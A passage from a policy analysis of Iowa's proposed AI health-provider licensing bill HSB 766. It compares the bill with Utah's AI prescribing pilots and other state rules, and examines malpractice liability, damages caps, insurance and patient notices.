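That is a drop of about a fifth within three months. The decline was larger at centers that had started with higher detection rates, The Hospitalist reports. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change between late 2021 and early 2022 may have caused the decline. Romańczyk said in Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* that the researchers don't know whether the doctors noticed less without AI or examined patients differently.

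If the effect is real and extends to other kinds of medicine, it weakens the long-term case for human review, since reviewers would become less able to do it. It is also a reason to worry about L3, because an L3 company would have needed human clinicians to take over its hardest cases, and those clinicians might have had less practice with ordinary ones. A board could respond by requiring supervisors to keep treating some patients without AI.

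### States that require a human

Some states have reserved certain care for people. The AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes several such measures:

- Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make independent decisions about therapy, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it writes. The law doesn't apply to physicians.
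- Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI that does what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not claim that their AI can provide such care.
- Texas lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they tell their patients and review the records it creates.
- Arizona requires a health insurer's medical director to review each denial of a claim as medically unnecessary and to use independent judgment.

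The Illinois and Nevada laws do more than require a human to check an AI's work. In Illinois, a therapist could read every message before an AI sent it and still break the law, because the AI may not communicate with clients in this way. HSB 766 took nearly the opposite approach. Its class C license covered "nondiagnostic therapy, coaching, or monitoring" by AI, and a company could have held it at L3. An AI therapist might therefore have been licensed in Davenport, Iowa, but illegal across the Mississippi River in Rock Island, Illinois.

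There is a reasonable case for stricter rules on therapy, because patients may not mention suicidal thoughts unless asked, and missing them can be fatal. Google's AI co-clinician made this kind of mistake in its simulated depression case. But a total ban also rules out supervised services that might help people on a waiting list. The studies of diagnosis described above provide little evidence on whether AI therapy works.

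Arizona's rule lets an insurer approve a claim automatically but requires a human to check a refusal, which is more likely to hurt the patient. A medical board could similarly let an AI renew a stable prescription on its own but require a physician to approve any decision to stop a drug, raise a dose sharply or tell someone with chest pain to stay home.

### Compared with no care at all

Supporters of the bill reply that critics are comparing AI with a physician whom some patients can't see. The Cicero Institute points to closing rural hospitals, scarce specialists and "dangerous wait times". If a patient would otherwise go untreated, an AI that makes some mistakes could still be the safer choice, and a rule requiring a physician's approval could leave that patient without care.

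Wu and colleagues provide some support for this. They scored the effect of doing nothing in their 100 cases and found a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of them. Individual AI models ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent, so even the worst model was safer than inaction. But physicians had already decided that these patients needed a specialist's advice, so inaction was unusually dangerous for them. For someone with a cold, doing nothing is usually fine and an unnecessary antibiotic is worse. Many people without a regular physician also get care eventually, from an emergency room or after a long wait, which is better than nothing but may be worse than prompt treatment by an AI.

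The reply is weaker as an argument for L3 over L2. Suppose a visit takes a physician 15 minutes and a proper check of an AI's decision takes 3. The physician could see 4 patients an hour or check decisions for 20, so supervised AI could reach five times as many patients. L3 would help most where no clinician could spare the 3 minutes, or where the AI was so much better than the available clinicians that their changes to its decisions did more harm than good.

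The bill also didn't limit L3 to people who lacked other care. The board could have restricted a company to shortage areas, which would have fit the argument for the license. But by default, a company could have offered the service to anyone in Iowa, including patients with a physician nearby.

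## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah has let several companies test AI that prescribes, under temporary agreements that each relax certain state rules for one company. In the best-known trial, Doctronic uses AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions. The AI is meant to work eventually without a physician's prior approval, but according to Tanner, a licensed practitioner still authorized every request as of early November 2026. The trial therefore can't yet show whether AI can safely prescribe by itself, as Iowa's L3 license would have allowed.

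### A temporary agreement with one company

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office and the agency that regulates an activity can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The agreement lets the company use its AI despite a rule that would otherwise prevent this, but the company must still obey every rule that the agreement doesn't name.

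| | Utah's agreement | Iowa's proposed license |
|---|---|---|
| Who could get one | A company whose product the state chooses to test | Any company that met the requirements |
| How long it lasts | 12 months, or three years with both possible extensions | Up to two years as a provisional license, then renewable |
| If the state doesn't decide | The company has no agreement | The company could get a default license |
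| How the state can end it | At any time and for any reason | For cause, with a right to a formal hearing |

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025 and announced it the following January. The text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce three sets of rules while Doctronic keeps to the agreed procedures:

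- the ban on unlicensed practice, as it applies to the AI's renewals
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them
- the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, for a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who never deals with the patient

The last item is in tension with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in which the office assures patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". The waiver would matter most later in the trial, when the physician named on a prescription might never have seen the request. Patients can still sue, because the agreement doesn't limit anyone's legal remedies.

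### How a renewal works

A pharmacist can usually dispense the refills left on a prescription without further approval, but once the refills run out, a licensed prescriber has to renew it. Doctronic's AI handles the renewal, and patients pay $4 for it, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It cannot renew controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics.

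Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The agreement sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The AI looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription at a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
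4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, symptoms, recent changes in health and any blood tests that were due.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

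Patients can ask for a human at any stage, and can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or by video. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose, so under these terms a company could use its AI to renew blood-pressure medicine but not to adjust the dose.

The physician's role shrinks over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
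| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the requirements for leaving phase 1. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If these are the groups, the whole list would need at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. The change is sensible because 250 renewals of mostly blood-pressure pills would provide little evidence about antidepressants.

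The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum rate.

Under Iowa's bill, the AI would have counted as advisory in phase 1 and needed no license for stable high blood pressure, but in phase 3 it would have needed an L3 license.

### Results so far

The fullest official account is a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written when the service had been live for about three months. By then the office had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analyzed the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk to the patient as none, minor, or minor to moderate.

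This is mildly reassuring, but the update doesn't give the number of renewals or the rate of disagreement. No serious incidents in 2,000 renewals would be much stronger evidence of safety than none in 50. Physicians were also approving each request, so a dangerous recommendation should have led to a disagreement rather than an injured patient. Doctronic assigned the risk ratings itself, and clinicians who see the AI's recommendation before deciding may agree with it too readily, as the dermatologists in the CORA study did.

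An outside firm deliberately attacked the system and found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and block controlled drugs. It had only anecdotes about benefits, such as praise for the service's languages and round-the-clock hours, because most benefits will be measured in later phases.

In July, the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)), but the trial was still in phase 1 four months later. The stricter rule for each drug group may explain part of the delay. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October, but Tanner described the pilot as still running in November, so the state has presumably extended it.

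### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it had launched. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made much the same argument in a letter to the office in May.

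The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office pointed out in their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the AI's questions covered side effects, interactions and whether the drug was working. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that the state's attitude was "no, you don't have a say in it".

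Physician review was a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it doesn't resolve the board's worry about phase 3, when most patients would get a renewal that no physician had reviewed. The safety of phase 3 depends largely on whether the AI can learn enough from a patient's answers and pharmacy records.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that question two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not blood tests, blood-pressure readings or a doctor's notes. A patient on lisinopril whose kidney function has worsened since their last appointment may feel well and collect their pills on time without knowing their latest test result. The AI might renew the drug, although a clinician with the full chart could see the problem.

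The office replied that human clinicians often renew drugs without looking closely at the chart either. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a long queue of requests with little review of each. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of a noncontrolled drug without the prescriber's permission. But the office admitted that these comparisons are limited, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face. It also accepted that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's AI deals with.

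The office considered making every patient either share their medical record or accept a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. It chose a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must recommend one of these and record the reason if the patient declines. The office argued that a strict rule would hurt access, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That seems overstated, because the strict rule would have excluded only patients who refused both options, and those with no record to share could have taken the free appointment.

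The office also defended the weaker rule by arguing that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Later in the memo, though, it proposed requiring test results for four drugs still on the list: the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel). For those three, it also wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before each renewal and patients to see a physician after about 90 days.

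The critics were right about some of the drugs, and their complaints led to improvements. The state has removed two drugs from the trial: flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had questioned, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. If the office had consulted the board before launch, it could probably have made these changes before any patient used the service.

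### Legion, August AI and Nolla

Utah has kept adding trials despite the dispute. It approved three more in October, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. The state now has at least four trials of AI prescribing:

| Company | What its AI may do | First-stage check | Needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | A practitioner approves each request | 250 prescriptions in a drug group and state approval |
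| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests | More than 98% agreement |
| August AI | Renew drugs on its own approved list | A physician reviews each renewal | Benchmarks in its agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and start treatment with creams and gels | Two physicians approve each prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

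A hard stop is a fact about the patient that requires the AI to refuse or call in a human. Legion's AI must hand patients over to a human if they are suicidal, show signs of mania or are pregnant, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives).

Nolla's trial is the closest to what Iowa proposed, because its AI makes a diagnosis and chooses a new drug. It was the first in Utah to cover initial prescriptions, and the service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). But the AI may treat only adults whose acne isn't severe, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects. A fifth company, Expect Fitness, may use AI to screen symptoms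 and guide physical therapy exercises, but not to prescribe.

Legion's 98 percent requirement allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. The next stage, in which physicians review 1,000 requests afterward, requires more than 99 percent, or at most nine disagreements. These are demanding scores, but an agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. An AI that disagreed with the physician once in 250 cases would pass even if, in that case, it had renewed the drug for a suicidal patient. Nolla's rule handles this better because a single missed hard stop blocks the move to the next stage, whatever the overall score.

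Nolla's lower score for agreement is also reasonable, since physicians can differ over which acne cream to try first and the wrong choice rarely does lasting harm. But inconsistent scoring makes it hard to compare companies. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in a piece for Penn LDI that licensing AI would require common standards for deciding when it is ready to practice.

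### The draft law

On November 24, 2026, the AI office posted a draft law for the 2027 session, written with state representative Dave Shallenberger. The office calls the text "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

- Assistive AI drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
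- Directive AI acts before a provider reviews the case, following an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review".

For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate the AI's output for that particular patient before it reaches them, and must be able to change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes:

- checking a sample of outputs
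- looking at an output only once the patient has received it
- verifying just that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand

Utah's test is much clearer than Iowa's bill, which never defined supervision. The physician watching a screen of 200 patients would fail it, because each prescription goes ahead by default. The physician with 18 seconds per decision would probably fail too, even if they clicked "approve" every time.

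The definition could also create problems for Utah's own trials. Phases 2 and 3 of the Doctronic pilot clearly don't involve meaningful review. Phase 1 may not involve it for some patients either, because a physician who has only pharmacy records and the AI's interview may have too little information to judge the renewal.

Directive and autonomous AI wouldn't meet the definition, but could still operate legally, though only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. These agreements currently last at most three years, so no company could run autonomous AI in Utah permanently unless legislators also changed that limit. After a successful trial, the legislature would have to decide what happens next, whereas under Iowa's bill a successful trial would have led to a full license.

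Under the draft, whoever controls an AI system that acts before a clinician reviews the case would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to deploy, direct or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no agreement with the state could waive this liability. The office had already objected in May to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

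### What the trials can show about a license like Iowa's

If the trials reach their later phases, physicians' reviews could show how often the AI renews a prescription it shouldn't. Referrals from pharmacists, who don't work for the company, would provide a second check. The state would also learn whether its own staff can spot a problem in monthly reports, which an Iowa board would have needed to do for many more services.

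Rare errors will be harder to find. Suppose a company completes 250 renewals and then another 1,000 without a serious mistake. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for rare events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400. If the company then served 100,000 people, that rate would mean about 240 serious mistakes. Physicians would be checking no more than a tenth of those renewals.

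The Doctronic trial, as designed, also won't show whether AI renewals make patients healthier, because the planned measures don't include a comparison group. The office acknowledges that the people who choose the service may differ from other patients. It hopes the renewals will help people who now run out of medicine, and it cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. To measure the benefit, the office could compare Doctronic's users with similar patients elsewhere on how regularly they take their blood-pressure pills and how well their blood pressure is controlled.

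Even excellent results would apply to only a small part of what Iowa's L3 license could have covered. Unlike a patient with new chest pain, someone renewing lisinopril already has a diagnosis and a drug chosen by a clinician. Utah has also excluded emergencies and unstable patients from its trials. Nolla's results will be more relevant because its AI starts from a patient's symptoms, but acne is rarely dangerous and a physician can easily check the diagnosis from a photograph.

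Doctronic could have argued that its good standing in Utah's program qualified it to apply for a license under the Iowa bill's reciprocity clause, even though its AI had never renewed a prescription in Utah without a practitioner's approval. An Iowa board would have needed to ask which phase the company had reached and how many prescriptions its AI had renewed on its own.

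## Who answers when a patient is harmed

HSB 766 would have made the licensed company the health care provider, so patients could have sued it for malpractice much as they can sue a physician. The bill would also have partly shielded the company's medical director and capped damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period. Its rule on software records would have allowed a company to delete the version of the AI that treated a patient while that patient still had time to sue.

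### The company as the clinician

The bill would have partly waived the ban on the corporate practice of medicine, but it still would not have let a company tell a human clinician what to decide. That limit would have protected the supervisor's judgment at L2, but L3 would have had no clinician making the decisions. The company would have set the thresholds at which its AI flagged a possible infection or sent someone to a hospital. Its owners might have been tempted to set them to save money, which is the kind of danger the ban exists to prevent. Patients would have had to rely on other safeguards, including the threat of a lawsuit.

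A malpractice claim normally depends on a provider-patient relationship, which creates the provider's duty of care. Under the bill, that relationship would have existed whenever a licensed company's AI served a specific patient who reasonably relied on it for a health care decision. Without such a rule, a software company can argue that it only supplied a tool. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. An L3 company could hardly have used that defense, since no doctor would have made the final decision.

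The best argument for licensing a company is that a harmed patient knows whom to sue. The Cicero Institute argues that mandatory insurance and bonding ensure there is money to pay a claim. Nonalgorithmic objects that a board can examine a licensed physician, discipline them and ask them to explain a choice, but can only fine a company or revoke its license. Licensing a company does weaken professional discipline, but a company can compensate a patient as well as a physician can if it has enough money. However, a company's owners usually aren't personally liable for its debts, and the bill would have allowed a large firm to put its license in a subsidiary with few assets.

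### A missed infection

Suppose HSB 766 had become law and a company with a provisional L3 license were treating common infections. On December 6, 2027, a woman tells the company's AI that she feels burning when she urinates and that her back aches. The AI doesn't ask about fever or chills. It diagnoses a simple bladder infection and prescribes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that works in the bladder but not in the kidneys. The infection has already reached her kidneys. Two days later she is in intensive care with sepsis, and she permanently loses much of her kidney function.

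She could sue the company, because its AI treated her and she relied on the diagnosis. To win, she would have to prove three more things:

- The AI's care fell below that of a reasonable and prudent clinician in the same or a similar specialty and setting.
- Better care would probably have prevented the injury.
- The injury caused her losses that a court can put a price on.

She has a strong case on the first point. A physician could read the conversation and testify that a prudent clinician would have asked someone with back pain about fever. According to FlowLawyers' *Medical malpractice*, Iowa requires an expert witness to hold an active license in the same field or a substantially similar one. This rule would be hard to apply literally, because only companies would hold an AI provider's license. A court would probably accept a physician who treats such infections, since the bill's standard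 is based on the one for human clinicians.

The company could not win simply by showing that its AI had met the board's benchmarks, because those would have measured performance across many patients, and a malpractice case is about one. Even if the AI missed half as many kidney infections as physicians do, its care of this woman could still have been negligent. The human standard could also help the company. If the AI had overlooked a faint pattern that no prudent clinician would have noticed, the woman would probably lose, even if a better AI would have caught it.

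The second point would be harder to prove. The company might argue that she was already so ill on December 6 that the right antibiotic would not have saved her kidneys. It might also argue that the AI told her to seek help if she got worse and that she waited too long.

The patient might also try to sue the medical director. The bill provided that being named medical director "does not create professional liability for the outputs" of the AI, and that the role was not the practice of medicine for individual patients. If the director had approved a script without a question about fever, she could argue that she was suing over that decision, not the AI's output. The director would reply that they never had a duty to her as a patient. The protection in version 2.1 of the model act is narrower. As quoted by Nonalgorithmic, it rules out only "per-se professional liability", which seems to leave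 more room for claims about a director's own mistakes.

Iowa's wording has another flaw. The shield covers the outputs of a company "acting within the scope of this chapter", but the bill puts an act within a company's scope of practice only if it meets the standard of care. A harmed patient could therefore argue that a negligent diagnosis was out of scope and that the shield didn't apply. A court would probably reject this argument, because a shield that disappeared whenever the AI was negligent would give the director almost no protection.

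If the company had built its service on another firm's language model, the patient might also sue that firm. The bill did not cover such claims, so hers would depend on ordinary negligence and product liability law. She would have to show that the model itself was at fault, and the firm might point to a contract that made the licensed company responsible for all clinical use. The pharmacist would normally be liable only for a separate mistake, such as ignoring an allergy on file.

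### What the insurance and bond would pay

The bill required malpractice insurance "equivalent to that required for a human specialist in the same field", but it gave no dollar amount. Many states don't require physicians to carry malpractice insurance and instead leave that to hospitals and insurers. If Iowa law didn't require specialists to carry any, a company could have argued that the bill set no minimum. The board could have fixed this with a rule.

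A specialist's policy is also too small for a company that treats far more patients. Suppose the company's policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, which are common limits for a physician. If the woman wins $1.9 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the company owes her the other $900,000. Suppose instead that the missing question about fever led to injuries in ten patients in one year, and each won $1.9 million. The insurer would pay $3 million of the $19 million total, and the company would owe the other $16 million. A physician can repeat a mistake too, but rarely with so many patients before somebody notices.

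The surety bond would have added little. A bond is a promise by a third party, usually an insurer, to pay if the company doesn't. Iowa's bond would have covered "claims or operational failures not covered by insurance", with a minimum of $50,000. That minimum is less than 6 percent of the $900,000 in the single case, and the bond might have had to cover other patients too. The bond was also payable to the state, and the bill didn't explain how a patient would get any of the money. The board could have required a larger bond, and it should have done so for a company with many patients and few assets.

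The insurance did have one good feature, "tail" coverage, which pays for claims made after a policy has ended. The bill required it because malpractice claims often arrive years after treatment. The tail had to last for the period in section 614.1(9) of the Iowa Code, plus one year. That section contains a two-year limit and a six-year limit, so the requirement could be read as three years or seven. Seven is the safer reading, since a shorter tail could run out before some valid claims arrive.

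### The cap on damages

Iowa caps noneconomic damages, which include pain, mental anguish and physical impairment, but not economic damages, such as hospital bills and lost wages. Five Republican senators and every Democrat voted against the current limits, which the governor signed on February 16, 2023, according to *Hidden Costs of Statutory Caps* (Moreland, 2025).

The Iowa Legislature's *Noneconomic damage awards against health care providers* sets the ordinary limit on these awards at $250,000. The limit rises to $1 million if the patient died, lost a pregnancy, was substantially disfigured, or had a substantial or permanent loss of a bodily function, and the jury finds that the lower limit would be unjust. If the lawsuit includes a hospital, that higher limit is $2 million. All three amounts rise by 2.1 percent each January from 2028, and the limit in force when the injury happened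 applies.

Suppose the jury awards the woman $900,000 in economic damages and $3 million for her suffering. Her kidney damage is permanent, so the limit for suffering is $1 million and she receives $1.9 million in all. The limit covers the whole case, no matter how many people she sues, but it is higher if she also sues a hospital. If the hospital had been slow to treat her sepsis and she sued it too, the limit would be $2 million.

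Under the statute's definitions, if she could prove only that the delay reduced her chance of recovery, her damages for that lost chance would count as noneconomic, so the cap would apply. But if she had died and left young children, the cost of replacing her care for them would count as economic and would not be capped.

HSB 766 applied these limits to companies with provisional licenses, on slightly worse terms than a human clinician gets:

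| | Human clinician | AI provider with a provisional license |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | $250,000, $1 million or $2 million | Same |
| Condition | None | Substantial compliance with the bill's disclosure rules |
| What removes the cap | Actual malice | Gross negligence, reckless disregard or willful misconduct |

If the company had known for months that its AI was skipping the question about fever and had done nothing, a jury might have found it grossly negligent. The woman could then have collected the full $3 million for her suffering. The cap would still have protected an equally careless physician unless the patient could prove actual malice, which is much harder than proving gross negligence.

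The bill favored provisional AI providers over software makers, but not over human clinicians. Software makers wouldn't normally have this cap if a patient sued them over a defective product. The Cicero Institute says it included the cap to encourage companies to enter the market.

A company with a full license might have had even more protection than one with a provisional license. The existing statute covers any "person or entity" licensed by the state to provide health care in the ordinary course of business. That seems to include a fully licensed AI provider, in which case only actual malice would have removed its cap, and the company would have had no reason to delay a full license to keep the cap. However, the bill's own cap applied only to provisional licensees, which suggests that fully licensed companies would have had none. The drafters probably didn't intend to increase protection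 after the trial period, and they could have settled the question with one sentence about full licenses.

### When the software could be gone

The two-year period for keeping each version of the AI would have started when the company first deployed it. Iowa patients can often sue after such a period has ended. The Iowa Legislature's *S.F. 2* summarizes section 614.1(9) as giving patients two years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the injury, and usually no more than six years from the treatment.

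Here is how the dates would work if the company had deployed the version that treated the woman on January 15, 2027:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | The company deploys the version |
| December 6, 2027 | The AI misses the woman's kidney infection |
| December 8, 2027 | A hospital diagnoses sepsis, and she learns of the injury |
| January 15, 2029 | The company may delete its copy of the version |
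| December 8, 2029 | Her two years to sue run out |

For almost 11 months, she could still have sued, but the software might have been gone. A patient treated by the same version on December 20, 2028, would have been worse off, because the company could have deleted its copy 26 days later.

The gap grows when an injury takes years to appear. If the AI had instead missed signs of a slow-growing cancer on December 6, 2027, the patient might not have learned of it until 2032. They could have sued until December 2033, nearly five years after the company was free to delete the version.

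LDM Law's *Iowa Supreme Court Applies Statute of Repose to Failure to Inform Cases* (2022) describes one such delay. A patient learned from a discharge nurse that she had a kidney mass, which turned out to be cancer, and said nobody had told her before. In 2018 she sued physicians and a hospital that had not treated her since 2009, and the court applied the six-year limit. That limit has two narrow exceptions: a foreign object left in the body, and fraudulent concealment, which the state's supreme court has recognized in a decision published by FindLaw. A company that deliberately hid its AI's mistake might therefore face a claim after the six years have passed.

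A missing copy of the software might not hurt the woman's case much if she only has to show that the AI's care was poor, because the conversation would show that the AI never asked about fever. The bill set no period for keeping conversations, although other laws on medical records might have, and the board could have written a rule. She would need the software more if she wanted to prove gross negligence and escape the cap. Her experts could run the same version 100 times with her answers. If it skipped the fever question in 60 of those runs, that would point to a fault that the company should have found in testing.

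The bill's only protection against deletion began when a company received formal notice of an investigation. From then on, the company could not alter or delete copies from the period under investigation. If the woman had complained to the board in early 2028 and the board had promptly notified the company, the company would have had to keep the copy. A complaint alone would not have triggered this rule, and the bill didn't mention lawsuits. But courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, so a letter from her lawyer would also have helped. Neither protection helps a patient who doesn't yet know that anything went wrong.

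The drafters evidently knew that claims could come late, because they tied the insurance tail to the same section of the Code. A better rule would require the company to keep each version for seven years after last using it on a patient, to match the longest period the tail could be read to cover. Storing large models for that long costs money, but probably little compared with malpractice insurance.

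### Dividing responsibility by control

The AMA's alternative begins with its October 13 framework, which would authorize a function of an AI system instead of licensing a provider. Authorization would require evidence that the AI could do the job, and would last only while the AI performed well. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework is built on four questions about which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. For example, an AI might be allowed to treat bladder infections in healthy adults but have to send anyone with back pain to a clinician.

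The AMA's liability brief of October 29 divides responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. In Nonalgorithmic's summary, developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can "meaningfully exercise". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when much of the technology is outside their control. The AMA also criticizes contracts that make a buyer cover the vendor's legal losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

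The two approaches have nearly the same result in the case of the missed infection. One company built and ran the service, and no physician made a decision, so the company would be responsible under either. They differ when several firms are involved. Suppose a clinic chain runs a chatbot that a start-up built on another firm's model, and the chain removes the question about fever to shorten the conversations. Under the AMA's approach, the chain should pay because it made the change. This is fair, and it gives every firm a reason to be careful about the part it controls. But the patient doesn't know who removed the question, and each firm may blame the others. Under HSB 766, the patient could have sued whichever company held the license, and that company could then have tried to recover the money from its suppliers. Utah's draft law would protect patients best of the three, because they could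 recover the full amount from any firm that controlled the system.

The AMA's approach is more useful when a physician supervises the AI. The physicians in the CORA study caught only about a third of the AI's errors, and it would be harsh to blame a supervisor for an error that the available records couldn't reveal. Bettelheim reports that the AMA gives the example of a physician who may be unable to verify a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results.

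In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and it wants hospitals and others to be responsible for harm from AI that they require physicians to use. The insurance and disclosure rules would help patients. The protection for physicians is riskier, because a supervisor who approves 200 prescriptions an hour might be using the product as its maker intended. Broad protection would give that supervisor less reason to slow down. The AMA represents physicians, so legislators should treat this request with the same caution as a request from AI companies for a damages cap.

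The AMA firmly opposes treating AI as a physician, and its policy, described in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI can't hold a physician's license. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the AMA on March 18, the day HSB 766 was introduced, went further. It proposed model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and sought to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The resolution was a proposal from members, not AMA policy, but it shows that some physicians would reject even a well-insured version of L3.

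### Licensing the AI itself

Some scholars who favor licensing focus on the AI's competence. In JAMA Internal Medicine, Bressman and colleagues propose a license for clinical AI modeled on how physicians qualify. An AI would pass tests, work under supervision and then practice within a defined scope, ideally under the new federal board mentioned earlier.

The argument for this approach is that it tests whatever makes the clinical decision. A national test would also spare each state from assessing the same product, and one body could compare results across companies.

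The analogy with a physician is limited because a company can replace its AI overnight with one that has never taken the examination. A licensing body would have to decide which updates require a new examination. If every small change required one, companies might put off fixing known faults.

An AI also can't own money or buy insurance, so even if the AI held the license, a company would still have to compensate the woman with sepsis. Legislators could combine the two ideas by requiring an independent test of each AI and holding the company that runs it liable for malpractice. HSB 766 came fairly close to this. It would have licensed the company and let the board recognize outside evaluations, but it left the board to decide whether an independent test was necessary.

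## What patients are told, conflicts of interest and payment

HSB 766 would have required AI providers to tell patients that an AI was treating them and to keep advertising out of consultations. It would also have opened private insurance, and possibly Medicaid, to these companies. The notices were clear but would not have covered how well the AI performed. The rule against steering patients to a company's own pharmacies had a large loophole.

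### The notices

The Iowa Legislature's text gives the exact wording of each notice. In substance, they are:

| | L2 notice | L3 notice | Extra L3 notice under a provisional license |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient learns | An AI makes and carries out the decision, while a licensed human supervises and can intervene | The provider is an AI, without routine human oversight | The state is still evaluating the service, and damages for pain and suffering may be limited |
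| What the patient can do | Ask for a human to review the decision, which may cost extra money or time | Go to a human clinician at any time | Nothing further |
| What the company must do | Give the notice | Get the patient's active acknowledgment before care begins | Give the notice |

Only L3 patients would have had to actively accept the arrangement, for example by ticking a box. L2 patients were the only ones who would have been told of a right to request human review. An L3 patient who doubted the AI's diagnosis would have had to find another clinician, explain the problem again and probably pay for the visit.

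Even at L2 the right is weak, because no other part of the bill creates it. The bill doesn't specify who must do the review, how soon, or what the company may charge. Read literally, the bill allows the company to refuse a patient's request for review.

The cap on damages covered every company with a provisional license, but only L3 patients would have been told about it. L1 patients would have received no notice, although they might have been relying on the AI in an emergency. According to the explanation attached to the bill, L2 and L3 patients would have given informed consent, but the bill itself required only the notices. Informed consent normally means that someone has explained the risks, benefits and alternatives.

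### Consent when no clinician is available

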